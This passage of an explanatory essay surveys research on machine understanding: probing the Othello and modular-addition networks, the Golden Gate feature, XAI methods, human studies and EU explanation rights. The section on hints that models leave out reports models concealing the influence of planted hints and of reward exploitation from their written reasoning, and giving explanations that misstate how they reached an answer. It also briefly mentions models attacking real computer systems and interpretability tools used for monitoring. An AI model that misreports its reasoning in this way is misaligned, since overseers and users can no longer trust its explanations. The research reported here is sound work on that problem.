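*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, 2023) proposes a broader test that treats understanding as an ability both people and machines can demonstrate. Its three kinds of question ask for information, for an explanation, and, like Woodward's, for what would happen if things were different. The student with the memorized sentence about global warming might pass the first two, but couldn't say what a volcanic eruption would do.

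The proposal improves on exams that mostly reward recall, but a published question about volcanoes soon becomes part of the text that new models train on. The examiners would therefore need a steady supply of cases that nobody has discussed. They would also need to test each of the three abilities separately, because a machine that passes the hardest questions may still fail the easier ones. In people the three abilities tend to develop together, but the potemkin results suggest that a model can have one without another.

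### Failures that people would not make

How much a test result shows depends on how likely it would be without understanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it and only 10% of those who don't understand it can. If we start out undecided about someone, a correct definition raises the probability that they understand to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

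Now suppose that a language model would define the concept correctly 95% of the time if it understood it and 90% of the time if it didn't, because the definition appears so often in its training text. The same answer then raises the probability that the model understands the concept only from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. It is almost no evidence of understanding, even though the definition is just as good.

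A failure can also be weaker evidence of a lack of understanding in an AI system than in a person. Someone who can't name a legal turn at a familiar crossroads probably doesn't know the streets, but the taxi network trained on wandering routes had learned the streets and lost track of its position. A language model that writes a bad rhyme may understand what a rhyme scheme is but have trouble with the sounds of words, because it was trained mostly on text. So neither an odd failure nor a brilliant proof is strong evidence of how much a system understands overall.

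The failure matters to anyone relying on the system whatever its cause, but the cause affects what would help. When Beckmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity during the ride to keep supplying its true position, its success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The same correction would presumably do much less for a network without a good map.

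## Experiments on what AI systems represent inside

Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi network's map of Manhattan by examining its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record every activation, and can also alter some and let the network continue from there.

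### Reading and altering activations

A probe is a small separate model that reads a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a passage mentions a politician. They run the model on many passages, some with politicians and some without, and record the activations in one layer as a list of numbers, x. They then train the probe to sort these lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

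score = w · x + b

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. A positive score means that the passage mentions a politician. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain this information or something closely related to it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that the choice of examples matters. If none of the passages without politicians mentions a person, the probe may only have learned to detect people.

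Even a well-chosen probe shows only a correlation. A network may carry information that it never uses, just as the wear on a car's tyres lets a mechanic estimate how far the car has travelled, although nothing in the car uses the wear to measure distance. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network relies on that information. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the input stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the alteration.

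### A board the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc.

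The network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of symbols, one for each square where a player had placed a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and the symbols didn't show which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been repeating memorised games.

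The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, which also preserves some information about the moves, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time. This suggests that the probe was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves.

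In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A weighted sum that indicates a black disc on one turn therefore indicates a white disc on the next. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes were almost perfectly accurate.

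To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues chose a position and changed one disc in the network's activations, for example from white to black on E6. They did this by repeatedly applying

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's report is from the altered board and α is the size of each step. They made the change in several successive layers, because the later layers also draw on unaltered activations and would otherwise partly restore the original disc. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This happened even with boards that could never arise in a legal game, which the network can't have met in training. Nanda and colleagues later controlled the moves more simply, by adding or subtracting the directions their linear probes had found.

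In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with newer and larger language models. Although the models differed in design, they developed very similar internal representations of the board.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2023, Nanda and other colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113², or 12,769, possible sums, few enough for a network to memorize. At first the network memorized the sums in its training data and got most of the others wrong. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

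Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's learned method, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, by analysing its weights and disabling parts of it. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle. One step is 360/113, or about 3.186 degrees, so 55 is a rotation of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a rotation of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 separately, because a full turn ends where it started.

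The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the standard formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 55 and 71 this gives

(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750

which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable.

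The network solves this problem by doing the same sum on five circles, each turning at a different speed, and adding the scores. The table uses two circles with invented speeds to show how this helps.

| Possible answer | Score on the slow circle | Score on a circle 20 times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
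| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14 but barely separates 13 from 30, which the slow circle rules out. With both circles, the closest wrong answers are 7 and 19, and the right answer, 13, leads them by 0.13 instead of 0.002.

Nanda and colleagues also disabled either the circle method or everything else at various points in training. They found that the method formed gradually, before the jump in accuracy, and that the jump came when the network shed the answers it had memorized. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favoured one compact method over thousands of separate answers. The networks showed grokking only when the researchers included such a penalty. Someone watching only the test scores would have thought the network had learned nothing general until the jump.

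### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The researchers studying Othello knew what to look for, but a large language model may represent millions of things, and nobody has a list of them. Its individual units are also hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores each feature as a direction across many units, and that these directions overlap slightly, so the model can store more features than it has units.

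Researchers often try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes the activations from one layer of the model, passes them through a much wider layer and learns to reproduce them. Training penalizes it for using more than a few units of the wide layer at once, so each unit tends to specialize in one recurring pattern. Researchers then look at which texts and images activate each unit.

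In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was given its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", text about it in another language or a picture. It responded most strongly only to this bridge, and weakly or not at all to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks, so it was more specific than "bridge" or "famous landmark".

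Templeton and colleagues then amplified the feature, a technique called steering. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model turned every conversation to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it was an AI and had none, but the steered model answered that it was the bridge.

This shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use. Suppressing a feature that the model has activated on its own, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the preeclampsia case, is a better test of what the feature normally does.

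### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of connection.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions and pictures of one thing | The bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Features that together make up a fact, such as Michael Jordan and basketball | The Othello board |
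| Principled understanding | Many separate facts, through one rule that produces them | Modular addition |

The Othello network goes further than storing a fact about Michael Jordan, because it updates its board after every move.

The classification is useful because it stops people from citing one of these experiments as evidence for every kind of understanding. A bridge feature, for example, doesn't show that Claude has any true beliefs about the bridge. The Othello and addition networks are also tiny, and each has a single task. Beckmann and Queloz compare the Othello work to experiments on fruit flies, since the board has only 64 squares and hides nothing from the players, unlike most of the world.

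In 2025, they also thought that language models were much better at applying principles from their training than at finding new ones during a task. Later successes on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this gap has narrowed.

### Rules of thumb beside general methods

Researchers have found general methods in larger models too, but usually alongside cruder ones. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the total at around 92, while others computed its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. The model combined these results to get the answer, 95.

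The Othello network also combines methods. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that some of its rules apply only to particular squares. One, for example, operates when a player takes A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how long the game has lasted and favour edge squares late in the game. Nanda and colleagues saw hints that the network relies less on its internal representation of the board in the final moves, perhaps because a simpler rule is good enough when few squares are left.

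Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for this mixture throughout a language model. They separated the parts of its weights that matter for many different inputs from the parts that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made the model much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

A crude method can also override a general one, so finding a general mechanism in a model doesn't guarantee that it will determine the model's next answer. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly handles the form of a logical argument. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", than an equally valid one about apples and fruit, because other mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the correct one.

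### The fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often understand something real, by his definition, but that their understanding is usually fractured. They tend to have a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited area, rather than a few principles that cover every case. A small change to the input can switch which rule applies and sharply change the output. Some rules rely on patterns found only in the training data, as when a program recognizes wolves by the snow in the photos. The network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and the network may mix several natural variables together so that none can be changed or reused separately.

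His own version of the addition experiment shows both a patchwork and the alternative. He trained a small network on 60% of the 12,769 sums and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got nearly all the training sums right but kept failing on the others for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Before then, its success on one sum was no reason to expect success on another.

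To find out what had changed, Freeborn examined the scores the network gave to each possible answer. The scores for any one answer form a 113-by-113 table, with one entry for each pair of numbers. Any such table can be written as a sum of regular waves. A table of unrelated, memorized entries typically needs waves of many frequencies, but a small set of waves is enough if the scores depend only on the total of the two numbers. The trained network's scores consisted mostly of waves from this small set. The same rule therefore seemed to produce all its answers, and its understanding of these sums was no longer fractured.

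Freeborn attributes the change to the subject having a simple rule that the network can represent, and to weight decay, which kept pushing the network towards that rule. Many systems lack one or both of these conditions. A patchwork is also easier to find because training proceeds by small improvements, and once the patchwork's errors are low, there is little pressure to reorganize it.

In a similar proposal that Freeborn discusses, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that training can split one ability into several disconnected copies and entangle each copy with unrelated abilities. Such a network might perform excellently but be hard to adapt, because changing one ability would disturb others.

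The fractured understanding hypothesis fits a good deal of evidence, including the orbit network that followed a different law of force in each sample of solar systems. But it is hard to test, because Freeborn says that fracturing is common without giving a way to measure how fractured a system is. His four case studies mainly cover networks that succeeded, so most of the support comes from other people's work, such as studies of arithmetic in language models. He also accepts that much human understanding is piecemeal. For example, people catch balls without using Newton's laws, and usually don't notice that they have no general theory.

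### Unused information and representations of nothing

A sceptic might compare the Othello board to a jet stream in a climate simulation. The simulation has no variable for jet streams, yet a program could find them in its output, and nobody would say that the simulation understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network represents the board so simply that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. That helps, but the editing experiments are a better answer because they show that the network's behaviour depends on this information, not just that someone can extract it. Freeborn draws the same distinction.

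The objection still applies to findings that nobody has tested by intervention. For example, Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together in the network, so that a plot of them looks like the board. They didn't check whether the network uses this layout. Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of this layout even when they replaced the network's activations with random combinations of the moves, so the probing method may create part of the pattern.

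A deeper objection is that a feature can correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge, and even affect the output, without being about the bridge. Any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz answer with two conditions that philosophers have proposed for a real representation. It must help cause the system's behaviour towards the thing it represents, and its connection with that thing must explain why the behaviour succeeds. Others add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that internal states can meet this condition because training selects them for what they do, which gives them a function they can fail to perform.

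These conditions seem reasonable, but they make aboutness depend partly on facts outside the network. Suppose Li and colleagues had used the symbol for A4 to mean the diagonally opposite square, H5, and had swapped every other pair of opposite squares in the same way. Othello is the same after a half turn of the board, so the random games would have produced the same kind of training data. An identical network would then have represented different squares. The case resembles that of the AI therapist and its patient Alex. Someone who agrees with Searle that no program can have thoughts about anything would deny that even a network meeting these conditions has states that are about the board, and no experiment on activations could change their mind.

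### The search for complete accounts

Each of these experiments explains a small part of what a network does. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain whole models by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that this had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

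Lindsey also gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Investigators have also needed to explain serious misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems. Tools that translate activations into words are making better progress than attempts to explain a model completely. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

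One such tool is the Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in a model's intermediate activations would affect its output, and uses these estimates to list the concepts the model is representing at that point. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards misleading data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A list of concepts can show that a model has considered a certain disease, for instance, but not how it got from the symptoms to that diagnosis.

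Even without a complete account of how a model works, researchers can show that it uses a particular representation, as the Othello experiments did. But they would need a nearly complete account to show that the model has no shortcut it might rely on in an unfamiliar case.

Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with later improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about individual units, researchers would still have to explain how enormous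 numbers of them combine to produce an answer.

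## Experiments on machine explanations and what people learn from them

Most people who rely on an AI system will never see its activations and will at best get an explanation of a particular output. If the system scores or sorts cases, the explanation is often a list of feature scores, which show how much each piece of information counted, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. A language model can also write an account of its own reasoning.

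### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's program scores each applicant as

score = income − 2 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. It takes another 10 points off anyone who earns less than 35 and owes more than 8, and it approves scores of 15 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 30 − 20 − 10 = 0, so the program turns him down.

SHAP is a widely used method for producing feature scores. It is based on cooperative game theory, which includes a rule for dividing winnings fairly among players (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026, *Explainable AI*). Here the players are income and debt, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and a typical one. Suppose a typical applicant earns £40,000 and owes £5,000.

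| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £5,000 | 30 | Approve |
| £30,000 | £5,000 | 20 | Approve |
| £40,000 | £10,000 | 20 | Approve |
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 0 | Refuse |

Lowering the income first subtracts 10 points, and lowering it after raising the debt subtracts 20. SHAP averages the two, so income gets −15. Debt also gets −15, and together they account for the whole drop from 30 to 0.

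These scores don't show that a third of the drop comes from the rule about low income combined with high debt. They also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If that person also earns £30,000 but owes only £5,000, income gets 0 and debt gets −20.

LIME, which fits a simple equation to altered copies of the application, could miss the combined rule. If the copies differ by only a few hundred pounds, they all lose the extra 10 points, and the equation gives one point for each additional £1,000 of income. The applicant would conclude that he needs to earn £45,000, when £35,000 would be enough because at that income he would no longer lose the 10 points.

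He would learn this directly from a counterfactual explanation, which would state that he would have got the loan with an income of £35,000. But he would also have got it with debts of £7,500. Methods for generating these explanations usually report the smallest change, and which change is smallest depends on the measure. The change in debt is smaller in pounds (£2,500 against £5,000), but the change in income is smaller as a percentage (17% against 25%). An applicant who hears only about income won't learn that he could have paid off some debt instead.

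Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, accepts that both kinds of explanation correctly describe part of what a program does. But because they describe only the program, the applicant could not learn from either kind whether people with low incomes and high debts really fail to repay their loans.

### Two standards of faithfulness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only produce the same outputs as the model from those whose steps also match the model's internal steps.

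Claude added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which is a correct way to add but not how it had reached its answer.

Researchers can rarely trace a model's steps in this detail, so most experiments change something that affects the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

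### Hints that models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023. They gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always (A), then a new question. The models had to write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option the pattern favoured, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

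In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the test on newer models trained to reason at length, with six kinds of hint planted in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

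*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to that option. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the hint.

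| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this option | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags in the question gave this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this option in an answer key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Under a second grading method, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the hints and the grading, and models can be safely compared only within one study.

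Users often see only the final answer, where models acknowledged the hint much less often. A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it. A keyword search can't establish that, because a model might mention the professor while reasoning and then simply write a short answer.

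These experiments probably make written reasoning look less faithful than it is on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Copying a professor's choice requires no reasoning, so the model can write almost anything and still give the same answer. But the paper also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

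### Using an explanation to predict a model

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model gives a patient's age as its reason for diagnosing heart disease, changing the age should be likely to change the diagnosis. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

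If an observer correctly predicts 80% of a model's answers without its explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25% of the possible improvement.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. The explanations improved observers' predictions for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

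GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation when presented with an imagined traffic accident in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have decided the first case.

The observers in this study were also AI models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such observers can bypass the explanations, so these gains may not carry over to people.

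Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of language models' odd behaviour in ordinary use. One model, Gemma, misread a short program that picked a random number. The program could return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The program had two inputs called "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

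The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether changes like this one would alter a model's behaviour. Giving the predicting model access to sparse autoencoders or two other tools for reading activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually revealed both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the feature had caused the behaviour. One tool's output made the causal connection explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

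### Whether models can report their own states

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. They infer that models have privileged access to themselves, or information about themselves that an outsider lacks. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such access. They trained two models on the same records of how one of them behaved, and the other model learned to predict that behavior just as well.

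The two results are compatible. A model's explanations might be unusually informative because the same learned habits shape both its explanations and its answers, even if the model cannot observe its own workings.

A more direct test is to insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference while the model processed an unrelated request. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

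Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not simply infer that state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as a state of its own, such as "a thought about love" rather than just an impulse to write "love". The experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

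Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that the models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed a model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too. This weakens the case for introspection, although they could not run these trials on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

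Even an accurate report may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a linear probe on its activations was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time on the same network before any training. The alteration evidently leaves an easily detected trace, and a model that can report that trace may be unable to report why it refused a loan.

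Models can also fail to report a state that affects their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed how the models behaved, and researchers could read it from the activations where the answer formed. Yet the models reported the state hardly more often than in control trials, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections without false alarms. This training might only give a model a detector for one kind of disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models process information about their internal states before answering, and regulate whether to express it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for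 privileged access mixed. That seems right, and none of this evidence justifies trusting a model's account of an ordinary decision without checking it.

### What explanations do for people

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people learn from seeing how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see a simple formula with only two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, as it was for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

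Most studies measure only how well people perform a task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Its figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Average benefit | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
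| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of those with the advice alone. Nearly all the improvement in the first row therefore comes from the advice. The 0.09 may be too high, because the average benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The average benefit was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could be due to chance.

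The average hides differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive writing, but they did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they contained hardly any useful information that people couldn't get for themselves. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment with 108 people making decisions about diabetes, written explanations were among the aids that improved accuracy.

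To benefit from explanations, people may also need to find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both, it did 0.30 better, but that figure is uncertain and could be slightly negative. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with similar people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

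That result makes sense if people have to learn how to use explanations. A doctor who never hears what happened to her patients can't find out which of a program's reasons to trust. Haag left out studies in which people got explanations only after a task, to prepare them for later tasks, so the small average is weak evidence about what people can learn over time.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

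*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, tested whether experts could learn something new from a machine. The machine was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that chess players didn't already have.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two. They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on examples of it, and new if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

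Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. Because there were only four players and no comparison group, practice or luck may explain part of the improvement. But the players could not have solved the new positions just by memorizing the moves they had studied.

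The grandmasters got no explanation in words. If they grasped the concepts, their understanding may have been tacit, like that of Lipton's person at the orrery. Vinuesa and colleagues hope that scientists can learn from networks in a similar way, but warn that explanations made up after the fact can create "a false sense of understanding". Testing people on new positions protects well against that, because a false sense of understanding wouldn't help them find the move.

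### The legal right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

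The Court decided that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Sending them a complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

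Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

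Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal would postpone the article that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86 itself, which makes the right harder to rely on in the meantime.

Neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires a system to understand anything. The lender in the loan example could comply with both by explaining one formula and one extra rule, though nobody would think the program understands debt.

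### Explanations as evidence of understanding

A model's good explanation, like a correct definition, is weak evidence that the model understands the subject. Even a faithful explanation may be evidence against understanding. If a model chose an option because a professor favoured it, an explanation that correctly gives this reason also shows that the model didn't work out the answer. An explanation is much better evidence if the model can use it to deal with a changed case. AlphaZero's concepts passed a test of this kind without any explanation in words.

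The same test works for people. Researchers can ask the refused applicant whether he would have got the loan with an income of £34,000. He can't tell if he has seen only the feature scores, but if he knows the rule, he can work out that he would score 34 − 20 − 10 = 4 and that the program would still refuse him. Páez's advice to aim for understanding instead of explanation is useful, provided researchers test understanding with questions like this one and don't just ask people whether they found the explanation clear.

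## Why harm, blame and discrimination call for causal reasoning

The refused applicant may also want to know whether the lender discriminated against him. This can mean asking whether the program would have approved him if he had belonged to a different race. Questions about harm and blame also often depend on what would have happened otherwise. A treatment harmed a patient if she would have been better off without it, and we don't usually blame someone for a death they could not have prevented.

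If harm, blame and discrimination depend on what would have happened otherwise, a system that only predicts outcomes can't apply these concepts reliably. As the earlier coin example showed, even a perfect trial may not reveal whether a particular patient would have recovered untreated. The argument doesn't apply to every ethical concept, since whether someone lied depends mostly on what they said and believed. But harm, blame and discrimination matter a great deal in medicine and law, and researchers have proposed precise causal definitions of all three.

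### Two treatments with the same survival rate

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Someone first chooses a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm of an action is then the average of

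max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U measures how well off a person is, and both values concern the same person in the same circumstances. Because of the "max", a patient who gains from the treatment counts as zero harm, so her gain can't cancel another patient's loss.

In their main example, half of all patients survive a disease untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so the survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is also 80%. A system that compared only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally.

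| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |

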